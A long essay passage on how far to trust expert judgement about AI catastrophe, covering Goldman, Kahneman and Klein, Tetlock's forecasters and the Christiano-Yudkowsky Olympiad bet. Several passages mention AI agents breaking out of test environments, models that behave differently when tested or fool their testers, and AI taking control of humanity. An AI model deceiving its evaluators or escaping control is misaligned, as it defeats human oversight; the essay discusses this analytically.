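Credentials are easier to check, but a novice has to ask what they certify. Goldman distinguishes two senses of "expert". An expert in the weak sense knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it. An expert in the strong sense also has many true beliefs about the field's main questions. A safety researcher's publications can show that she is an expert in the weak sense. Nobody can yet confirm that anyone is an expert in the strong sense on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, because that would require knowing the answer.

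Goldman illustrates the effect of interests with a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for studies funded by drug companies. Some of the gap may be because the companies picked more promising drugs. AI researchers have interests on both sides, since staff at AI companies gain if the public thinks the technology is safe, and safety researchers attract funding if it seems dangerous. Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole field more serious than one person's financial interest, because a novice who asks for a second opinion will get the same bias again.

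An expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence, according to Goldman. He argues that she can assess it without being an expert herself, because some questions become easy to answer with time. Very few people in 2001 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can infer that he has some special knowledge.

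AI researchers also make claims that anyone can check later, such as whether a system will pass a certain test by a certain year. Many of their past statements are vaguer, so critics have to interpret them. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticizes several of Yudkowsky's earlier views in arguing about how far to defer to him. After readers commented, its author said he would add caveats to one example or drop it, because what Yudkowsky had done could be read more favourably.

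Levy concludes that novices use tests like these to extend trust they already have. A professorship, for example, will impress someone who trusts universities but not someone who thinks they are corrupt. If a novice trusts the wrong people to begin with, using the tests won't correct that mistake. This seems right about most of what she can find out about an AI researcher, but less true of the eclipse, where she needs to trust only whoever kept the list of predictions. However, the question she cares about most will never become that easy to check, at least not in time to be useful.

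### Ngo and Christiano on unexplained confidence

In 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons for expecting AI to kill everyone. Christiano (2022) replied with his own lists in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, but in the comments he put that risk closer to 20% than to 99.99%. The discussion there soon turned to whether Yudkowsky's confidence could be reasonable if he couldn't explain it.

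Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had debated Yudkowsky at length, thought that someone who understood these ideas well enough to justify such confidence would have found them easier to explain. A commenter asked why an expert couldn't have correct intuitions before she could explain them. The commenter added that people who don't trust her may reasonably ask for an explanation, but that her own confidence should depend on how likely she is to be right, not on how easily she can persuade others.

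Ngo called this a judgement call and described three things he looks for. An expert should find explaining her view to other experts much easier than explaining it to the public, and much easier than persuading those experts. Her intuitions are also much more likely to be correct if she has a clear sense of what evidence would strengthen them. Ngo didn't think Yudkowsky did particularly well on any of these. In their debate, he had pressed Yudkowsky for predictions rather than explanations of past events. Yudkowsky seemed confused about why this mattered, which lowered Ngo's trust in his intuitions. Ngo thought that if Yudkowsky was withholding important ideas about how intelligence works, he should say so to let others take that into account.

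Christiano agreed that intuition might justify high confidence without a clear explanation, but thought it usually has to be grounded in something that others can eventually examine. An expert who has used her intuitions to predict things can generally show this by recording predictions a few years ahead. If she never does, she should worry that hindsight makes her past predictions seem better than they were. If she has instead checked her intuitions against kinds of reasoning that people already trust, she doesn't need to be able to write down a convincing argument, but she should turn out to be right more often than her opponents when others examine particular disputes in detail.

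These are good tests, but an expert can fail some of them and still be right. The neonatal nurses couldn't at first explain their suspicions, but they knew that a positive blood test would confirm them. A mathematician with a sense of which conjectures are true can point to the ones that someone later proved. So it is more worrying if an AI researcher can't say what would strengthen her intuition than if she can't say where it came from.

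The commenter's distinction is also right, and it explains how two reasonable people can have very different levels of confidence in the same claim. Suppose a researcher has kept a private diary of her hunches, and nine in ten have come true. She may be justified in holding the next similar hunch with 90% confidence. A listener who has never seen the diary lacks that justification and may reasonably stay near 18%. If the researcher publishes the diary, most of the gap should close. If she has no diary and only remembers being right a lot, her own confidence is less justified too, because people remember their successes more readily than their failures.

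The discussion also showed that an outsider could mistake silence for agreement. One reader said he had written down his disagreements with Yudkowsky but kept them private. Others said they held back because the site had become hostile to people who disagreed with its most prominent writers.

### How far to defer

Philosophers disagree about what a person should do with her own opinion once she has found a real expert. Linda Zagzebski argues for replacing it with the expert's. If a person has good reason to think she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out herself, the authority's belief should replace her own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. If she keeps weighing her own reasons, she will sometimes overrule the expert, and on average she will be right less often.

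Jennifer Lackey objects that this leaves people defenceless when an expert says something outrageous. A patient who reads on the packet that the maximum dose is two tablets should not ignore that because an excellent doctor has written "twenty". Lackey compares an expert to an adviser, whose opinion is evidence that a person weighs along with everything else she knows. A person who applies Bayes's rule treats an expert's opinion in the same way.

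The two views are closer in practice than they sound. Suppose a doctor's yes-or-no diagnoses are right 90% of the time and a patient's own guesses are right 60% of the time. Suppose also that both answers are equally likely beforehand and that the two people's mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the doctor is right 86% of the time, so the patient should always accept the doctor's diagnosis, as Zagzebski recommends. But she should be 86% confident in it if her own guess was different and 93% confident if it was the same. If she simply replaces her opinion with the doctor's, she will be 90% confident in both cases and lose a little information. She loses far more in the rare case where she knows something decisive, such as what is printed on the packet.

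Zagzebski's rule applies only when a listener has good reason to think the authority is more reliable than she is on the question at hand. She has such a reason with the doctor, whose diagnoses other people have checked. With AI risk, she has only indirect signs of how reliable a researcher's p(doom) is, so she would be rash to replace her own 10% with the researcher's 60%. It makes more sense to give the researcher's estimate some weight, even though she has to choose how much.

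Gregory Lewis defends epistemic modesty, the view that a person should give her own conviction no extra weight just because it is hers. On this view, she should look beyond any single expert and adopt roughly what the best-informed people think as a group, even if her own argument still seems convincing to her. She can keep track of both her private impression and her considered view. Hinton did something similar when he gave one estimate of his own and a lower one that allowed for other people's opinions. Listeners who want to combine several experts' opinions need the private impressions, because the considered views already reflect what other experts think.

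Modesty is less helpful when it isn't clear who the best-informed people are. The PhD student tries to follow it and wonders whether the relevant experts are safety researchers, AI researchers in general, or only those who have seriously considered the other side's arguments. She ends up with a probability of 5% to 95% that AI will reach human level at tasks such as research and strategic planning within 10 to 40 years, and of 0.1% to 95% that a permanent catastrophe will follow if it does. Multiplied together, these put the probability of such a catastrophe anywhere from 0.005% to about 90%. A range that wide avoids arrogance but gives her hardly any guidance about what to do.

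### What courts and governments can require

Some critics reject the argument's second premise because they don't count an expert's intuition as evidence at all. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* uses "evidence" as people do when they speak of evidence-based policy, to mean results that withstand wide scrutiny and replication, and contrasts it with opinions, intuitions and anecdotes. The dispute is partly about what the word means. Institutions often have good reason to exclude information that an individual shouldn't ignore. Nadia's warning can raise a listener's credence from 10% to 18% and still fall far short of what a ministry should require before it acts.

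One example from the American courts is *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), a U.S. Supreme Court case about Robert Joiner, an electrician who often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid that cooled his city's transformers. In 1983 the city discovered that some of the fluid contained PCBs, a group of hazardous chemicals. Doctors diagnosed Joiner with lung cancer in 1991, and he sued the manufacturers. He had smoked for about eight years, but his expert witnesses thought that the chemicals had probably contributed to his cancer.

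The trial judge examined whether the data supported this opinion. The experts relied on studies in which infant mice developed cancer after massive doses of PCBs were injected into their stomachs or abdomens. Joiner was an adult who had been exposed to far weaker concentrations, and he had a different kind of cancer. The experts also cited four studies of people. The researchers in one declined to attribute the deaths they found to PCBs, and another study never mentioned PCBs. The judge excluded the testimony, and the Supreme Court held that the judge was entitled to do so.

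The Court accepted that experts commonly extrapolate from existing data. But it said that judges don't have to admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit*, or unsupported word, and may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. The decision allows judges to exclude such testimony but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't imply that the testimony is worthless. Goldman notes that courts decide what to admit on the assumption that any expert a jury hears is likely to influence it. A judge may therefore exclude an opinion that deserves a little weight because jurors might give it too much.

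A judge applying this standard would probably let an AI researcher testify that agents like those she had tested sometimes break out of their environments. The judge would be less likely to admit her opinion that much more capable systems will disempower humanity. Extrapolating from today's agents to those systems resembles extrapolating from infant mice to an electrician, and the researcher would have to explain why it is reasonable.

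But courts have a rule for when the evidence falls short. If Joiner couldn't prove his case, he lost. A commenter on *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* pointed out that policy usually has no such rule, and that keeping things as they are is also a decision with consequences. The author replied that money not spent on AI could go to causes with much better evidence. That is a fair answer for a charity choosing between malaria nets and AI research, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether companies may train a more powerful system, because the government has to rely on somebody's judgement either way.

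## Conditions under which expert intuition is reliable

A government that has to rely on an expert's judgement can at least ask whether the expert has had a chance to develop it. Kahneman and Klein think this requires a situation with cues that regularly signal what happens next, and long practice with quick, clear feedback. If either is missing, they see no reason to trust the intuition, however sure the expert feels.

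### How two opponents came to agree

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein were psychologists from rival schools, and they expected to disagree. Kahneman's school looked for errors in judgement. As a young man he had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and he felt he could predict how well each would do in combat. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he felt the same insight just as strongly with the next candidate. He called this the illusion of validity. Klein had started by studying fire commanders, whose first idea was usually good enough.

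After several years of discussion, Kahneman and Klein concluded that each had been right about the professions he knew best. A burning building probably gives some sign before it collapses, and the neonatal nurses had learned to recognize signs of infection in infants. Public information gives no such sign that a share price is about to rise, because buyers would already have acted on it and pushed the price up. So a fire commander's hunch about a building deserves more trust than a trader's hunch about a stock. Their remaining differences were mostly emotional. Kahneman enjoyed seeing overconfident pseudo-experts proved wrong, and Klein enjoyed hearing about formal procedures that failed.

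The cues don't have to be perfect. A good poker player loses many hands and still wins in the long run. But misleading feedback can be worse than none. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments with such feedback "wicked". His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who often predicted correctly which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease, so every new case seemed to confirm his skill.

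Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it depends largely on how well a person's information fits together, not on how good the information is. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About half the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT gave the wrong answer, even though it takes only a few seconds to check. Similarly, an AI researcher who has heard five versions of the same argument may feel more confident than a colleague who has done one good experiment.

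### Clinicians and simple rules

Much of the sceptics' case goes back to a 1954 book by the psychologist Paul Meehl. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared the forecasts of human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical rules. *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* gives a typical example, predicting professors' ratings of new PhDs from their exam scores, grades and letters of recommendation. In Meehl's review, the rules were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information that the clinicians had. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 2000 review of 136 such comparisons. The rules did better in 63, the clinicians in 8, and there was no real difference in the other 65.

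Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, showed one reason for this. He used the answers of 29 clinical psychologists who had judged, from 11 personality-test scores per patient, how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best reproduced the clinician's own answers, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The resulting model followed the clinician's general approach, including his mistakes, but wasn't affected by fatigue or distraction.

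The model was more accurate than the clinician in 25 of the 29 cases. The advantage was small. On a scale where 0 means no relation to the actual diagnoses and 1 means a perfect one, the typical clinician scored 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. An equation from earlier research on judgement shows where the difference came from:

$$r = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

Here $r$ is the clinician's accuracy, and $R_e$ is the accuracy of the best possible weighted sum of the scores. $G$ is how closely the clinician's own weighted sum agrees with the best one, and $R_s$ is how closely his judgments follow his own sum. $C$ measures any valid insight in his departures from it. The model always follows his sum, so its accuracy is $G R_e$. For the typical clinician this was 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. His $R_s$ was only 0.77, which reduces 0.31 to 0.24, and the insight in his departures added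 back less than 0.05. The clinicians noticed some things that a weighted sum misses, but this added less accuracy than they lost by departing from their own rules.

Even the best weighted sum reached only 0.46, so the scores were weak cues. Kahneman and Klein think people find strong cues quite well if they get enough quick feedback, but have trouble detecting weak ones and using them consistently. They don't conclude from such results that clinicians are stupid.

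Nobody can build a rule of Meehl's kind for AI catastrophe, because that would require many similar cases with known outcomes. Goldberg's method doesn't need outcomes, so in principle somebody could ask an AI researcher about hundreds of imaginary scenarios and model her answers. The model would be more consistent than she is, but it would reproduce any misconception she had, so it would be useful only if her judgement was better than chance.

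### Tetlock's political forecasters

The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested people whose work is more like forecasting AI. In a study that ran for almost 20 years, he asked economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists to forecast events such as elections, wars and recessions. The experts usually divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or higher (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*). Tetlock then scored their answers for calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities matched how often the events happened, and for discrimination, or how well the experts distinguished events that happened from those that didn't.

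*Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that 284 experts made about 29,000 predictions. *Don't trust expert predictions* (Marginal Revolution, 2005) gives a total nearly three times as large, 82,361, probably because it counts each of the three outcomes separately. In the lead essay of Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011), Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner write that the average expert was slightly more accurate than random guessing and slightly less accurate than a rule that always predicted more of the same. They add that formal statistical models did better than any group of experts.

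The experts who forecast better differed from the rest in their style of thinking rather than their qualifications or politics. Tetlock called the less accurate group hedgehogs, because they explained everything with one big idea and often called things certain or impossible. The more accurate group, the foxes, drew on many ideas and often said "however". Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* reports that foxes forecast better inside their own field than outside it, while the opposite was true of hedgehogs. Perhaps knowing more about a subject gave hedgehogs more ways to defend what they already believed. If so, deep knowledge of AI could make a researcher with one big idea less reliable about AI than about other subjects.

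Kahneman and Klein take Tetlock's study to show that nobody can make accurate long-term political forecasts. They argue that the twentieth century would have been very different if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, but that nobody can say how.

Later evidence is more encouraging for shorter periods. Tetlock had promised anonymity to the experts in his first study, so they had little to gain by being accurate. From 2011 to 2013, five research teams competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence community. The tournament had more than 200 questions, on subjects such as oil prices and clashes between China and Japan in the East China Sea. Each year, Tetlock's team put its top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, to work together. Their scores didn't fall back towards the average the next year, as they would have if the forecasters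 had merely been lucky. So there were valid cues for these questions, and some people could use them.

But the organisers could only score questions settled during the tournament. Gardner and Tetlock compare political forecasts to weather forecasts, which are good for a few days and no better than a coin toss after a week. The superforecasters' success therefore doesn't show that anyone can foresee how AI will affect the world decades from now.

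### Skilled at one task, unskilled at another

A person can meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions in one part of her job and not in another. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed experts who had shown skill, such as astronomers and test pilots, and experts who had done badly, such as stockbrokers and court judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for example, may be good at judging whether a company's customers will pay what they owe and much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

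Weather forecasters are another example. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) reports that when meteorologists gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They find out within a day whether it rained, and they get this feedback for years. But they are less successful at forecasting hail. Similarly, a financial analyst can learn to estimate what a company is worth but not to predict whether its share price is about to rise, although she uses the same figures for both.

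The analyst can't tell which of the two judgements to trust by how they feel. Kahneman thought this often led to overconfidence, because professionals get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks and carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones. The experts Klein studied seemed to have this problem less. Structural engineers, for example, know which questions to send to another kind of engineer. They work with standard methods and clear feedback, and they suffer directly if they are wrong.

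### Five judgements about AI

An AI researcher's p(doom) depends on several judgements that she has had very different chances to learn.

| Judgement | Cues | Feedback | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this training run work? | How fast the model's errors are shrinking, results of smaller runs | Clear | Hours to months |
| When will AI have a certain capability? | Trends in computing power and test results | Clear if someone wrote down a date and a test | Months to decades |
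| Will this safety method fail in present models? | Failures of similar methods, the model's behaviour under attack | Clear if the method fails, unclear if it seems to hold | Days to months |
| Would a far more capable system take control? | Behaviour of weaker systems, which may not be a valid cue | None so far | Unknown |
| How would governments respond? | Their interests, their response to other dangers | Clear for a particular law, ambiguous for a whole policy | Months to years |

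The first judgement comes closest to meeting both conditions. A training run is the process in which a model learns from data, and a researcher may watch hundreds of small ones in a year. If she says that a run looks wrong and can't explain why, her colleagues should probably listen. She has less practice with the largest runs, which are expensive and rare. If she stops every run she distrusts, she also never finds out which ones would have recovered. Larrick and Feiler describe the same problem with managers, who see how the people they hired turn out but not the people they rejected.

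Forecasting AI capabilities is harder. Over a year or two, the trends probably contain useful cues, and a researcher can check her forecasts soon enough to learn from them. A thirty-year forecast gives her only one result in a career. She also gets less practice than the number of forecasts suggests, because the same mistake can affect many of them. If she predicts when AI will gain twenty different abilities and overall progress is faster than she expected, she may be wrong about all twenty for that one reason.

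People who test safety methods often get quick feedback, because a successful attack on a safeguard is usually obvious. A tester can therefore learn to recognise weak methods, but learning to recognise strong ones is harder. If a method survives a month of testing, it may be sound, or she may not have found the right attack, or the model may behave differently when it isn't being tested. A pessimist who expects every method to fail eventually will also see many failures that seem to confirm her view, without ever seeing clear evidence against it.

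Nobody has practiced judging whether a far more capable AI system would take control. Researchers have seen weaker systems break rules, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but they don't know how closely such incidents are related to a takeover. Future feedback would also be one-sided, because people could see many powerful systems fail to take over but might not survive to learn from one that succeeded. A run of good outcomes would be some evidence of safety, but it could also make people feel safer than they are.

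Diplomats and superforecasters have more practice than AI researchers in predicting what governments will do, and their judgement is more reliable on narrow questions, such as whether a parliament will pass a bill this year. But nobody is likely to be good at predicting how governments would behave in an AI emergency. Gardner and Tetlock describe an Egyptian deciding whether to join a protest in 2011. Going would be safe if everyone else went, and dangerous if everyone else stayed at home. Millions of people were making the same guess about each other. A government deciding whether to shut down its most powerful AI systems would similarly have to guess what its rivals would do.

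When a researcher says "20%", she combines all these judgements, though the result may feel like a single impression. She may be right to trust her sense of how models behave in training. But she can easily carry the confidence she has earned there over to her views on takeover and on governments, as happens with Kahneman's financial analysts.

### Whether skill in the parts carries over

One side in this dispute thinks Kahneman and Klein's conditions are enough to show that nobody is skilled at predicting AI catastrophes, because skill takes practice and nobody has had any with such events. This would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that forecasters' hunches about AI deserve no more belief than anyone else's. Research on expertise partly supports this side. Larrick and Feiler report that skill in one field transfers very little to others, so a chess player who is good at escaping checkmate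 is no better at detecting fraud. Even within a field, experience can fail when something important changes. Kahneman and Klein mention experienced firefighters at a skyscraper where the heat shielding of the structural supports had unexpectedly been damaged, a situation they had never had a chance to learn about.

The other side answers that every event is new in some respect. In *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) respond to the old objection that unique events have no probabilities. They argue that whether an event counts as unique depends on which events one compares it with, and that people can learn to forecast such events better. No two elections are the same, but some people are good at predicting them. On this view, a researcher can judge the risk of an AI takeover well without having seen one, provided she is good at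 judging how training shapes a system's behaviour, how safeguards fail and what systems do when they get the chance, and at combining these judgements.

People can also learn about disasters without living through them. Larrick and Feiler point out that people don't have to find out for themselves which mushrooms are poisonous, because earlier people did and passed on the knowledge. Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, where mistakes hurt no one. AI researchers could similarly train small models to deceive their testers, then practise catching them.

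People can learn to recognise poisonous mushrooms without eating them only because others ate them first, and a flight simulator is useful only because engineers already know how a real aeroplane behaves. Nobody knows how a far more capable AI system would behave. Practice with small models is useful preparation if such a system follows the same regularities as today's systems. But it may understand its testers well enough to behave just as they hope, in which case the cues that researchers have learned to rely on will fail when they are most needed.

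Many people who are very worried about advanced AI argue that a highly capable system would behave quite differently from a weak one. If they are right, the intuitions they developed by working with weak systems are a poor guide to a highly capable one, including the intuition that it would be dangerous. Someone who feels reassured because today's models are mostly well behaved has the same problem, since she also assumes that what she has learned from weak systems will carry over to more capable ones.

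Both can still rely on arguments. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, and a person can work something out correctly without having practised it, as astronomers have done with large asteroid impacts. A researcher who doesn't meet the conditions can therefore still make a case, but it has to rest more on the reasons she can explain.

An experiment could partly test whether researchers who are good at everyday judgements, such as which runs and safety methods will fail, are also good at predicting how new models will behave in situations where earlier models gave no clear precedent. Before a new generation of models appears, researchers with good and poor records on everyday judgements would make these predictions, as would well-informed outsiders. Their predictions would be compared with a simple rule that the new models will behave like the old ones. If skill carries over,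 the researchers with good records should do best. If they do no better than the outsiders, they are in the same position as Tetlock's experts, whose long-term forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

The questions would have to include worrying behaviours that do not appear as well as ones that do. Otherwise someone who always expects the worst could score well in a bad year without being able to tell which behaviours will appear.

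The test should also cover longer periods. Suppose the skilled researchers are right 80% of the time about the next generation, 70% about the one after and 62% about the third, while outsiders are right 60% of the time throughout. The researchers' advantage has almost disappeared by the third generation, so there is little reason to prefer their intuitions about much later systems. If they were still right 78% of the time about the third generation, there would be much more reason to prefer their intuitions about the tenth. But that would still be an extrapolation, because a system able to take control might differ from all the earlier ones in a way that matters to the prediction.

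## How forecasts by AI experts have turned out

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but AI researchers have been making forecasts with dates for more than fifty years, and some of those dates have passed.

### Predicted arrival dates since 1972

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how long computers would take to reach adult human intelligence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his results. About one in six said 20 years, which proved wrong in 1992. Another 19% said 50 years, and in 2022 no computer had anything like the full range of an adult's abilities.

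By 2006, expectations had changed. At a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 123 people answered a question about when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of these, 41% said it would take more than 50 years, and another 41% said it would never happen.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed the history of AI predictions in 2012. Müller and Bostrom, citing their later work, say that such predictions are often inaccurate, and add that they tend to fall about 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. If people in 1980 and people in 2005 both say "in 25 years", the second group has apparently learned nothing from the first group's mistake. Such a forecast also carries little risk for the forecaster, who will probably have retired before anyone can check it.

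In Müller and Bostrom's survey, run in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040, about 27 years later, machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts asks about a more demanding standard, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its respondents' date for a 50% chance was 2047 in the October 2023 survey, 24 years ahead, and 2042 in the December 2024 one, 18 years ahead.

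So the forecast date is no longer receding, and it came five years closer in little more than a year. That doesn't prove the 2047 forecast wrong, because nobody knows the true date yet and the two surveys reached different people. But if the later answers are more accurate, the earlier ones put the date too late, which is the opposite of the mistake Michie's optimists made.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

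The best record of scored AI forecasts comes from a tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). From June to October 2022, the researchers asked 89 experts on various threats to humanity and 80 superforecasters to explain their probabilities to each other. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have known answers. Four of those 38 concerned tests of AI, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

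| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But improvements in language models probably raised all four results, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. If the other three were bound to happen whenever an AI won gold at the Olympiad, only the Olympiad result would count, and the ratio would be less than 4 to 1.

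AI experts may have forecast AI progress better than superforecasters simply because specialists are usually optimistic about their own subject, and AI advanced quickly. Climate experts also expected faster change than superforecasters did, but their forecasts were less accurate because climate technology advanced slowly. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

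Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule.

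Participants also misjudged how much computing power AI developers would have. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, their forecast of the most expensive training run by 2024 soon proved wrong. They were also wrong about how much computation a dollar would buy, and the actual figure fell outside the range they had been 90% confident in. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who had used the computing power advanced AI might need to estimate when it would arrive, was wrong about computation per dollar too, but by less.

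It is less clear whether these results apply to people who build AI. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most of the others, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*. He dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, so he may have missed some who had it. But the organisers seem to have chosen experts for their publications on catastrophic risks, which people can write well about without having trained a model.

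### Whether accurate forecasters are more worried

The tournament also provides the most direct test so far of whether people who forecast the near term accurately tend to share a view of long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so neither side can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

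When the Forecasting Research Institute could score participants against real outcomes, the more accurate ones did not tend to give lower estimates of risk. An earlier result had seemed to favour the sceptics. In 2023, when almost none of the questions had answers, the Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* instead measured how well participants predicted what other participants would say, and those who were best at this gave lower estimates of risk. But a person can know her colleagues' opinions well without knowing much about the world.

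The later result is weak evidence too. Most people's accuracy on 38 questions depends partly on luck, which obscures any real connection between skill and worry. If skill accounted for 20% of the variation in scores and luck for the rest, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would appear as only about 0.13, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 169 people. The scores also combine questions about AI with questions about hydrogen prices and bioweapons. Accuracy on the AI questions alone might be better evidence of someone's judgement about AI risk, but there are even fewer of those questions.

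The Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to AI or long-range questions. The superforecasters had an excellent record before the tournament but then did worse than the specialists on AI.

### Forecasts made since the tournament

At least one result from after 2022 suggests that AI experts' forecasts are still too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of AI experts that the Institute surveys repeatedly. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the panel's median forecast was 14%, and AI reached 33%.

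Some of the panel's forecasts are harder to interpret. Experts estimated what share of panelists would say in 2030 that progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as the probability of that scenario, then corrected it after criticism. The two differ because an expert who expects the panel to split 23 to 77 whatever happens would answer 23% however likely she thought rapid progress was.

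People may disagree about whether a forecast came true. ForecastBench is a test that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey, published in February 2026, that asked superforecasters when AI would beat them on the test. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute claimed that AI had matched them. *The copier line* recounts that Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in superforecasters, objected that all the human scores came from a single round in July 2024. Good Judgment also found that one system's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, so the system may have done little more than repeat them. Forecasts of parity in 2026 were therefore correct only if the comparison was fair.

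The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own predictions for the year ahead. Of the 59 it made from 2018 to 2024, it counts 31 as correct, 8 as partly correct and 20 as wrong. Only 2 of the 10 from 2025 were fully correct, and 5 were partly correct. The editors say they prefer to predict unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and a hit rate of about half would be impressive if most of these events were improbable. But readers can't tell whether the editors were too confident unless the editors also say how probable they thought each event was.

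### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky gave probabilities when they made a public bet, but they had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but complained that Yudkowsky could hardly collect his winnings until just before the world ended.

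Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad as the subject of their bet. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in at least one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on the question, said at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

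In July 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that its Gemini Deep Think system had solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems perfectly. The contest's coordinators had graded its solutions and given it 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI had already announced the same score. Before the results came out, someone who was apparently Christiano had commented on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about his bet with Yudkowsky, and set out terms for conceding. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the outcome.

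Yudkowsky won the bet, but the 16% probability he gave implies that he too thought an AI would probably not win gold. Christiano gave 8%, so the likelihood ratio between the two forecasts is 16/8, or 2. A listener who had trusted both men equally would now give Yudkowsky two thirds of her trust and Christiano one third. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92/84 in Christiano's favour, and her trust would have shifted only to about 52% for Christiano and 48% for Yudkowsky.

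Even a ratio of 2 is probably too high as evidence of who understands AI better. Christiano called the bet mostly a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Christiano thought it reasonable not to change one's mind much about either of them, and one commenter suggested a ratio of about 1.05, which would hardly change anyone's opinion.

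Christiano had looked hard for a surprise that would count against him, and he found one in the gold medal. He also wrote down in advance how a gold medal would change his views. It might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%. These figures fit the averaging rule that Carlsmith relied on. Since Christiano thought a gold medal only 8% likely, the absence of one should have lowered his 25% only slightly, to just under 24%.

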